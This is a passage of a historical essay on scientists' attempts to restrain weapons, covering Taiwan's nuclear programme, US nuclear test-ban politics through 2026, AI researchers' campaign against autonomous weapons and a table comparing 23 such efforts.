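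Albright thinks a bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely and might have cost Taiwan American military aid. The 1985 order supports the first point, because Taiwan would have assembled its weapons over several months, probably during a crisis, giving China a strong reason to strike before they were ready. Wu had warned of the same danger.

Chang says he feared "ambitious politicians" would use the weapons (Taipei Times, 2017), and he told the BBC that they might have tried to retake the mainland. He claims Chiang Ching-kuo's stepmother and a group of generals had set up their own chain of command to speed up the work. Albright and Stricker's research suggests a less aggressive purpose, since Taiwan's leaders seem to have believed that announcing a bomb would be enough to deter China. Chang also took seriously Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's threat to use force if Taiwan acquired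 nuclear weapons, and he did not want Chinese people on both sides killing each other.

The BBC reports that Chang began to question the programme after the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, but by then he had been informing on it for about two years. Cheung's version, that the accident strengthened a conviction he already had, fits the dates better. Chang also told the BBC that the most important reason he agreed was the CIA's promise to keep him safe.

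### What advice needs and what disclosure needs

Chiang asked for Wu's opinion, read it within weeks and accepted all of it, which is access most scientists in Wu's position never get. But Chiang wanted to keep the option of a bomb, and his officers ran the laboratories. Wu went back to the United States to lecture that September and could not check what they did. Khrushchev had at least told Sakharov, another insider who wrote to a ruler, that he was rejecting his advice. Chiang agreed with Wu and continued the programme more slowly. Such advice can end a programme only if the ruler wants to hear it and can make the laboratories obey.

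In his interviews with the BBC and CNN, Chang describes no attempt to persuade his superiors. He could succeed without agreement from anyone in Taiwan if an outside power wanted the programme stopped and could punish Taiwan for continuing. The United States had wanted good relations with Beijing since Nixon's presidency, and it supplied Taiwan's weapons and reactor fuel. But relying on Washington meant that it set the terms. Unlike Wu, who could propose a compromise that kept the reactor, Chang had no say in whether it survived.

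Few governments are as exposed to pressure from a single ally as Taiwan's. Burr notes that Washington could not change the course of India or Pakistan in the same years. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre, gave the British press details of the country's secret weapons work. Israeli agents kidnapped him and he spent years in prison. Israel kept its weapons because the United States, the only country with comparable influence over it, did not press it to give them up.

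## Ending underground nuclear tests, 1977–2026

The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, and Jimmy Carter wanted to end those too. Four days after taking office in January 1977, he called for a complete halt to all nuclear explosions, and Leonid Brezhnev soon replied that he was ready to cooperate. According to *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard, 2012), a study based on Carter's papers, American, Soviet and British negotiators had settled 90 to 95 per cent of a treaty by the end of the year. The Soviet Union even agreed to suspend its "peaceful" nuclear explosions, used for projects such as digging canals, which American officials feared could hide weapons tests.

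### The laboratory directors and Carter

Opponents of a ban had usually argued that the Russians would cheat. Under Carter, Kincade observed in *Banning nuclear tests*, they put more weight on whether American warheads would still work. Warheads spend decades in storage, where their explosives and electronics can deteriorate. Half of their tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen that strengthens the explosion, decays every twelve years. Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, said they could not keep enough confidence in the warheads without testing. Carter's science adviser was Frank Press, a seismologist whom Kennedy had sent to Moscow in 1963, and he had more authority on detecting Soviet tests than on the reliability of old American warheads.

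The Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed a complete ban since March 1977, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). The laboratory directors' warning gave them a technical reason for their opposition. At a White House meeting on 2 May 1978, General David Jones cited it along with doubts about verification, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*. He conceded that the directors had been thinking of a permanent ban. Everyone else at the meeting could accept a temporary ban. Defense Secretary Harold Brown preferred to announce in advance that tests would resume afterwards, partly to help the laboratories keep their staff.

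On 20 May Carter gave up the permanent ban and decided to seek a five-year ban instead. He had also ruled out tests of a kiloton or more during the ban. FAS's *Public Interest Report* praised the decision and disputed the laboratory leaders' belief that they had to keep testing indefinitely. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* shows that three weeks after Carter's decision, James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, was pressing for three years instead of five.

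Schlesinger also arranged for Agnew and Batzel to meet with Carter for almost two hours. In *Harold Agnew Speaks Out*, published in Los Alamos Science, Agnew said they had "turned Carter around", and that he knew this because they had made so many enemies on the other side. Opposition of this kind is good evidence of influence, but here Agnew himself is the source for it. He also said they had stopped Carter from introducing a test ban, although Carter had been negotiating one since 1977. The directors more likely helped to delay a treaty that the Joint Chiefs were already resisting, and to shorten its proposed duration.

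On 15 August Richard Garwin wrote to Carter with Norris Bradbury, Agnew's predecessor at Los Alamos, and J. Carson Mark, who had led its theoretical physicists. *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* (Garwin, 1995) summarises the advice he had given since that year. Garwin wrote that atoms do not age, so a country can rebuild a warhead as it first built it. He advised engineers to keep to the original materials and dimensions and not try to improve the design. The three men knew as much about warheads as the directors did, but they made their case by letter, whereas the directors had spent an afternoon arguing theirs in the president's office with a cabinet member's support.

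Other matters also delayed the treaty. The historian Olav Njølstad, whose work Leonard discusses, found that Carter decided in the summer of 1978 to put off the test ban until the Senate had approved a treaty limiting long-range missiles. In January 1979 Carter secretly offered China help with underground testing without first telling the State Department. The Senate never voted on the missile treaty because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Reagan decided in 1982 not to resume the test ban talks, and FAS told its members that he had buried the ban.

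### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan's officials replied that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and might be cheating with small explosions at its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Seismic stations in Norway monitored the other Soviet site, in the Arctic.

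That October Evgeny Velikhov, Gorbachev's adviser on missile defence, met the physicist Frank von Hippel in Copenhagen at a celebration of Niels Bohr's centenary. Velikhov suggested that a credible outside group might check whether the Soviet Union was testing. Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*, describe how von Hippel went looking for one. He found three candidates:

- an association of members of parliament from many countries, which could not take part unless the United States also stopped testing;
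- Jack Evernden, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, whose agency needed the Reagan administration's permission;
- the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group whose physicist, Thomas Cochran, wanted stations near both countries' test sites.

The Soviet foreign ministry had turned down the NRDC's proposal. Von Hippel recalls that a colleague suggested trying the Soviet Academy of Sciences instead. In May 1986 Velikhov, just back from Chernobyl, signed an agreement for the Academy. Instead of relying on government money, the NRDC raised a million dollars from American foundations. By July, seismologists from the University of California were recording on a granite outcrop less than 200 kilometres from the test site.

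The Politburo had not yet approved the visit. By Velikhov's account, its hardliners objected strongly, and when Gorbachev suggested to him afterwards that they drop the idea, he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The quotation comes from von Hippel, who heard it from Velikhov, so its wording is less reliable than the sequence of events. Velikhov had used his closeness to Gorbachev, whom he advised, to act first and get approval later, which Sakharov had never been able to do.

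The first recordings showed earthquakes and no nuclear tests. They gave scientists data for designing a network inside the Soviet Union that could verify a ban on all but very small tests, though they could not prove that the country had never cheated. At a conference in Moscow that month, von Hippel showed Gorbachev why it had become harder to hide a test in the shaking from a large earthquake. An earthquake's signal is strongest at low frequencies, so a small explosion can stand out once seismologists remove those frequencies. In his example, from a station in Norway, the hidden Soviet test had a few per cent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

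The stations weakened the American argument that Moscow would never allow foreign monitoring on its soil. Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three inspections a year, but Gorbachev was now letting in Americans without asking for anything in return. On 8 August Edward Markey, a congressman from Massachusetts, displayed a recording in the House of Representatives. The House voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet moratorium continued.

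The United States did not stop testing. House leaders dropped the provision in October 1986, just before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik, and Reagan's officials still wanted tests to develop new weapons. The Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. Von Hippel thought the public had responded far more weakly than in 1958, perhaps because underground tests produced no frightening fallout. Governments later built on the idea of monitoring each other's sites. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other country's test site, which helped settle the dispute over how to enforce the 150-kiloton limit of 1974.

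### The law of 1992

After 1986 the argument moved to Congress, which controlled the money for tests. In October 1987 three Livermore managers made the case for testing in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), which described the history of faults in warheads already in service. That month Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, finished a secret assessment for members of Congress that found much less need for tests. Senators who favoured a ban could now cite a weapons scientist who still worked at Livermore.

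Protesters in Kazakhstan helped close the main Soviet test site in 1991. By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia and France had suspended their tests. That year Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached an amendment to a spending bill that paused American tests, then allowed at most 15 more before 30 September 1996 to correct safety or reliability problems. After that date the United States could test only if another country did. President Bush disliked the amendment, but the bill also paid for a particle accelerator in Texas, and he signed it a month before the presidential election. The last test listed in the Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2000) took place in September 1992.

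The end of the Cold War probably explains the timing better than anything scientists did. The Kazakhstan project mattered earlier because it gave congressional supporters of a test ban an answer to the question of cheating. Von Hippel and colleagues credit it with reviving the idea in Congress. All four had worked with Velikhov, and Cochran had proposed the project.

Clinton then had to decide whether to use the 15 tests. Hazel O'Leary, his Secretary of Energy, listened to outside critics as well as the laboratory directors and advised Clinton against testing. Schlesinger, Carter's Secretary of Energy, had brought only the directors to him. In July 1993 Clinton extended the moratorium.

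### What a small test can show

In 1995 negotiators in Geneva were drafting a complete test ban, but the nuclear powers disagreed on what "complete" meant. Some officials understood it to allow explosions equal to a few pounds of TNT, and others up to 100 tons. In Washington some officials and members of Congress wanted to keep tests of several hundred tons. The Department of Energy asked JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who had advised the government since 1960, whether such tests would help keep the existing warheads safe and reliable.

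Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist and former member of PSAC, chaired the study. Garwin joined it, and Drell recruited four veterans of the weapons laboratories as full authors. Seymour Sack of Livermore and John Richter of Los Alamos had long designed the first stage of hydrogen bombs, and John Kammerdiener of Los Alamos had long designed the second stage. Robert Peurifoy had been a vice-president of Sandia, the laboratory responsible for a warhead's non-nuclear parts.

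The first stage of a modern warhead, the primary, contains a hollow plutonium shell. Ordinary explosives crush the shell until its atoms begin to split. Deuterium and tritium gas inside it then fuse and release neutrons, which split much more of the plutonium, a process called boosting. If boosting fails, the primary may be too weak to set off the second stage. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) defined a warhead's performance margin as the smallest yield expected from the primary minus the smallest yield needed to set off the second stage. Ageing can use up this margin. Engineers could widen it without any test, for example by changing the amount of boost gas or replacing it more often.

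They then considered tests of different sizes.

| Force of the test | What it could show | The group's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 4 pounds of TNT | Whether a warhead would stay safe if its explosives went off by accident | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | How the plutonium behaves before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| About 500 tons | Whether the gas ignites and begins to burn | Useful only if the tests never stopped |
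| More than 10 kilotons | Whether a repair to a badly faulty warhead worked | Necessary only in an emergency, after leaving the treaty |

The 500-ton test was the hardest case. Engineers would replace ageing parts for decades and would want to test each rebuilt warhead, so a few years of permitted tests would not help with later repairs. A treaty that permanently allowed such tests would have limited only the size of tests. Garwin added that nobody knew whether the first moments of burning were a reliable sign of full performance. If they were less sensitive to ageing than the final yield, the tests would miss real faults. If they were more sensitive, engineers might redesign a good warhead and then need a large test to check the new design.

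The study supported a permanent ban on certain conditions. It assumed that the United States would not design new warheads, and it called for steady funding for inspections, laboratory experiments and the factories that make replacement parts. It also relied on the standard clause that lets a country leave a treaty when its supreme interests are at stake.

### Clinton chooses zero

The group had agreed on its conclusions by 16 July, and Drell spent the following weeks briefing senior officials, including the heads of the three laboratories. On 4 August a senator read out a passage from the summary to support spending $50 million on the smallest kind of test. Garwin said the passage was taken out of context. The Department of Energy gave Exon the full text that day, and it became public. On 11 August Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" ban. He also promised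 about $4.5 billion a year for stockpile stewardship, a programme to maintain the warheads without testing. The laboratories stood to gain new computers, giant lasers and steady work, and their directors pledged their best efforts to make the programme succeed.

The study reached officials before they decided and addressed the exact choice they faced. Because four of its authors had spent their careers in the laboratories, opponents could not dismiss it as the work of outsiders, as they could with most earlier advice against testing. But Clinton had other reasons to choose a ban on all nuclear explosions. In May the countries without nuclear weapons had agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers had promised to conclude a test ban by 1996. France had provoked protests by announcing a final series of tests in the Pacific, and on 10 August it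 accepted wording that banned all nuclear explosions. A total ban was also easier to negotiate than one with a small limit, since the nuclear powers each wanted a different limit. Without the JASON study, Clinton would probably still have signed a test ban, but perhaps one that permitted small explosions.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and Clinton signed it. It bans every nuclear explosion, underground or anywhere else, but does not define the term. It also provides for a worldwide network of more than 300 stations and laboratories, which use much the same methods that the Geneva experts reviewed in 1958. The treaty cannot come into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, including the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

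### The Senate votes no

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, and for two years no committee acted on it. Democrats kept demanding a vote, and in the autumn of 1999 Republican leaders suddenly agreed to one. Garwin complained in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and US National Security* that they had allowed only 11 days and had "outfoxed" the treaty's supporters.

On 7 October the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. All three said that the warheads were safe and reliable at the time. But the stewardship programme was only a few years old and its most important machines were unfinished, so they could not promise that it would replace testing in the long run. Paul Robinson of Sandia was the most doubtful. Clinton's officials found the testimony encouraging, given the difficulty of the programme, while the treaty's opponents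 focused on the directors' unwillingness to guarantee the warheads without testing. Nobody could have given that guarantee for decades ahead, and the JASON scientists had not offered it either.

Six former secretaries of defence wrote to the Senate opposing the treaty, including Schlesinger, who had opposed Carter's ban, and Melvin Laird, who had wanted to give up germ weapons in 1969. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported it. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans in favour. Approval needed 67 votes. The directors' doubts gave senators a respectable reason to vote no, but most Republicans were already unwilling to give Clinton a victory eight months after his impeachment trial.

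The United States kept its moratorium anyway, under presidents of both parties. Since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons. By February 2025, 178 countries had ratified the test-ban treaty, but it could not enter into force because eight of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires had never ratified it and a ninth, Russia, had withdrawn its ratification in 2023.

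### The order to resume testing

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon, which his administration calls the Department of War, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, discussed the order with a colleague in a podcast, *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025). They pointed out that the Pentagon does not test warheads and that the Department of Energy already tests them constantly without nuclear explosions. The order might have meant nuclear explosions or only missile launches, and statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not clarify which. A few days later the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions.

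Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists widely agreed full tests would harm the United States, because other countries would follow and use them to catch up. James Killian had made the same argument to Dulles in 1958. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so Chinese designers would have more to learn from new ones. Brandon Williams, Trump's nominee to run the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, had told senators in April 2025 that he would not advise testing.

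The older case against tests has weakened because the JASON study assumed that the United States would design no new warheads, and the Trump administration is now pursuing them. U.S. laboratories still hope to do this without explosions. *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (nuclear-news, 2026), which reproduces a Wall Street Journal article, describes a fusion plant under construction in New Mexico that would expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast by the end of the decade. If the new designs depart far from those already tested, the assurances of 1995 will no longer cover them.

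American officials accuse China of testing in secret and suspect it of using decoupling, Albert Latter's 1959 idea of muffling a blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off ordinary explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connected the experiment to the allegation against China. The experiment can help seismologists recognize a muffled explosion, but it cannot show what happened at the Chinese test site. The test ban treaty would let inspectors visit a suspicious site, but only once it is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

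The United States and China were meanwhile discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons had expired in February 2026. On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks, but set no date. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions no commitment on testing. By early December 2026, more than a year after Trump's order, the United States had apparently not carried out a nuclear explosion.

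## AI researchers and autonomous weapons, 2015–2026

In July 2015 artificial intelligence (AI) researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. They wanted to stop these weapons before armies had them in large numbers. A few roboticists had campaigned on the subject since 2009, but the letter was the first attempt by many of the field's leading figures to persuade states to forgo a weapon.

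### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition is hard to apply. Warships have long carried guns that track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew would react too slowly. The Israeli Harpy, a weapon from the 1990s, flies over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar. Both weapons choose their own targets, so they meet the definition. With some newer drones in Ukraine, the pilot marks a tank on a screen and software steers the last few hundred metres. These drones fall outside the definition because a person has chosen the target. So does software that only suggests targets to an officer, even if the officer approves each one in seconds.

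A government can define "autonomous weapon" so that a ban would not cover its own weapons. British military doctrine in 2011 reserved the term for machines that understood a commander's "higher-level intent", and no such machine existed. China told diplomats in 2018 that the term meant weapons that nobody could stop after launch.

A group of government experts has been negotiating a common definition of autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covers any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The group spent months on single words, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, describes how the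 chairman restored "identify" and replaced "user" with "operator".

The chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the final version on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, and the group had rejected proposals to base it on a weapon's purpose or main function. A gun with an automatic mode therefore seems to count even if its crew usually fire it themselves. If officers pick out a particular enemy formation, the weapon attacking it may fall outside the definition. If they name only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon identifies which objects belong to it, the weapon is autonomous. Soldiers may find that line hard to draw when a formation scatters or mixes with other vehicles.

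### The open letters

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the 2015 letter. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. They expected an arms race that would obviously end with autonomous weapons becoming "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They noted that most chemists and biologists did not want to build chemical or biological weapons and had supported the treaties against them. They also feared that autonomous weapons would turn the public against AI in general.

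| Date | Who signed | What they asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2015 | Eventually more than 4,000 AI and robotics researchers, and many others | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| August 2017 | 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk | That the states in the Geneva talks find a way to protect people from these weapons |
| July 2018 | More than 2,000 individuals and over 160 organisations, including DeepMind | Strong laws against lethal autonomous weapons, and a promise by the signatories never to help make or use them |

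The 2017 letter did not propose a ban, though newspapers reported it as a call for one. Some of the founders may have signed because the letter was vague.

### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made the fullest case against autonomous weapons. He spoke to the diplomats in Geneva in April 2015, and in 2017 he showed them *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones recognise students by their faces and kill them.

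His argument starts with the number of people an attack requires. An army that wants to fly 10,000 armed drones by remote control must recruit, train and command thousands of pilots. If the drones choose their own targets, a handful of people can launch all 10,000. A few grams of explosive can kill a person at close range, so each drone can be small and cheap. At an illustrative $500 apiece, the attack would cost $5 million, about as much as two or three cruise missiles. The maker needs no uranium or other rare material.

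Russell concluded that such drones would be weapons of mass destruction that almost anyone could buy. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they would leave buildings standing, and the attacker could choose victims by age, sex or appearance. A dictator would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Russell's reasoning resembles Meselson's argument that germ weapons were dangerously cheap, but Russell had no substitute to offer an army that wanted to hit tanks and trenches, whereas Meselson could point to nuclear weapons.

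### The case against a ban

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks robots could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, because a robot does not take revenge and, with no life to protect, can hold its fire until the target is certain. American diplomats argued in 2018 that greater autonomy could make attacks more precise. This does not answer Russell's warning, which concerns people who want to kill civilians, since better recognition software would make their weapons deadlier. Arkin himself favoured a moratorium until the machines could obey the laws of war at least as well as people.

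Defenders may also need autonomy, since a crew cannot aim by hand at dozens of drones arriving together. The 2015 letter allowed for this by calling for a ban only on offensive autonomous weapons. That distinction is hard to write into a treaty, because software that detects drones can be adapted to detect people.

The American and Russian governments say existing law is enough. It already requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever the weapon. Supporters of a treaty reply that this law puts duties on people, but a commander may be unable to foresee what a machine will attack. If the machine kills the wrong people, a court may find that nobody killed them intentionally or recklessly.

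The most influential objection in Washington was that rivals would cheat. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, advised the United States not to support a global ban. Its members included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google, both well-known AI researchers. The commission doubted that Russia or China would keep such an agreement and saw no practical way to verify it. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test but not a software update that makes a remotely piloted drone autonomous. Supporters of a ban have suggested limits that inspectors could see, such as a minimum size for armed drones, and have proposed that manufacturers check their customers, as the chemical industry does. These measures might prevent swarms of tiny drones but would do little about larger ones.

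### Twelve years in Geneva

Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in May 2014. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) blames the lack of results on the convention's consensus rule, which lets one country block a proposal that all the others accept. It says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have exploited the rule. In 2023 the members told the expert group to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the agreement would be legally binding.

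Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote, though these do not bind states. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each draft resolution before the full Assembly does.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
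| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

Much of the movement comes from delegations that attend only one of the two votes. For example, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* lists five that voted yes only in the full Assembly in 2024. The change in the United States' position was more significant. It supported the 2023 resolution but voted no in December 2025, with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China and Turkey abstained. In the same session the United States also opposed a resolution on military AI in general, after backing a similar one in 2024. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes its objection to an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward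 global governance. In the autumn of 2026 the First Committee passed another resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The expert group finished its text in Geneva on the night of 4 September 2026, and all 128 members of the convention accepted it. Turkey agreed only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Turkey added that the words "control" and "human judgment" did not require a person to direct the weapon at every moment. Campaigners quoted in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

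The convention's review conference met from 16 November to decide what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law already covered the weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

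On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The members will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by 2026. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark, a machine learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states thought it "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts may now draft a complete agreement instead of just its elements, but either the United States or Russia can still block the agreement in 2028.

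### What armies did meanwhile

In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether any drone had chosen and killed a person on its own.

Cheap drones have since become one of the main causes of casualties in Ukraine, as Russell's argument about cost would suggest, but people still pilot most of them. Jamming gives both sides a strong reason to make drones autonomous, because a drone that finds its own target does not need a radio link. Some units avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes growing deployment of autonomous weapons, especially drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars.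 The Associated Press is more cautious, reporting activists' claims that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few places but are not yet widespread. Much of the difference probably depends on whether drones count as autonomous when a person has chosen the target.

American policy has never prohibited autonomous weapons. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before the armed services receive them. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

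### Whom the researchers reached

The researchers relied on public letters, the press, and talks to diplomats in Geneva. They had no classified study and no committee close to a president, and the diplomats they addressed carried out policy that defence ministries had largely settled. The AI researchers who served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had official access, but the commission advised against a ban.

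No state is known to have cancelled an autonomous weapon because of the researchers' appeals. Belgium may have come closest to changing its policy, though it was not developing any such weapons at the time. Scientists there published their own letter in December 2017, and the following July the Belgian parliament called for a ban and for keeping the weapons out of the country's forces.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping accepted one related limit, agreeing that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning otherwise, so this required them to give up little. A year later the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

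Researchers had more success with the institutions where they worked or hoped to collaborate. In 2018 more than 50 of them threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms manufacturer. KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop lethal autonomous weapons, and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

### Refusing to supply the software

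In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Google let its contract lapse and promised not to make AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, took a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Officials said they had no plans for either of the excluded uses but would not let a supplier set limits on the armed forces. On 26 February Dario Amodei, the AI researcher who runs Anthropic, refused to remove the limits.

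Amodei wrote that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power autonomous weapons, but he did not ask the government to renounce such weapons. He said they might one day prove critical to national defence and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. Improvements in the software will weaken his objection but strengthen Russell's, because more capable weapons are also more useful for mass killing.

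On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. That night OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained safeguards on surveillance and the use of force. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably been punishing the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation while it considered the case.

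Armed forces could have obtained autonomous drones even if every maker of large AI models had refused to help. A drone can recognise a vehicle with a much smaller image-recognition program running on board, and many companies can write one.

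## Which conditions separate the successes from the failures

Scientists have tried to stop or limit weapons from Niels Bohr in 1944 to the AI researchers of the past decade, with results ranging from flat rejection to a signed treaty. The table compares 23 attempts to help identify which conditions went with success and which were just as common in failure. Its last column rates the evidence that the advice influenced the decision. "Strong" means papers from the time show officials using the advice before they decided. "Moderate" means the advice arrived in time and matched the outcome, but other causes could have produced that outcome. "Weak" means the only evidence is timing or later claims, and "none" means the government rejected the advice.

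| Attempt | Route | Argument | Moment | Organised opposition | Counter-experts | Result | Evidence of influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bohr, 1944 | Friends, then Churchill and Roosevelt | Tell Stalin before a race begins | Before the first test | Churchill | None prominent | Rejected | None |
| Franck and Szilard, 1945 | Laboratory report, petition | Surprise use will start a race | After the main recommendation | Groves, Byrnes | Oppenheimer's panel | Rejected | None |
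| Oppenheimer's committee, 1949 | Official committee | Hydrogen bomb immoral and unnecessary | Review after the Soviet test | Joint Chiefs, Strauss | Teller, Lawrence | Rejected | None |
| Oppenheimer's panel, 1952 | State Department panel | Test ban without inspectors | Weeks before the test | Pentagon | None prominent | Rejected | None |
| Pauling, 1957–58 | Petition, press | Fallout kills | Alarm after Bravo | AEC | Libby, Teller | Added to public alarm | Weak |
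| Killian and PSAC, 1958 | White House committee | A halt preserves the American lead | After Sputnik and the Soviet halt | AEC, Pentagon | Teller | Moratorium until 1961 | Strong |
| Kurchatov and Sakharov, 1958–62 | Direct to Khrushchev | Deaths; tests help the Americans | After Khrushchev had decided | Weapons ministry | None prominent | Rejected | None |
| Wiesner, 1961–63 | Science adviser | Five inspections are enough | After the Cuban crisis | Joint Chiefs, senators | Teller, Latter | No complete test ban | Weak |
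| Adamsky and Sakharov, 1963 | Memorandum through a minister | Partial ban needs no inspectors | After the Cuban crisis | None known | None known | Partial ban | Weak |
| Wu, 1967 | Chiang's request | Cost, foreign suspicion | Before the purchase | Defence ministry | Chungshan Institute | Purchase stopped, programme continued | Strong for the purchase |
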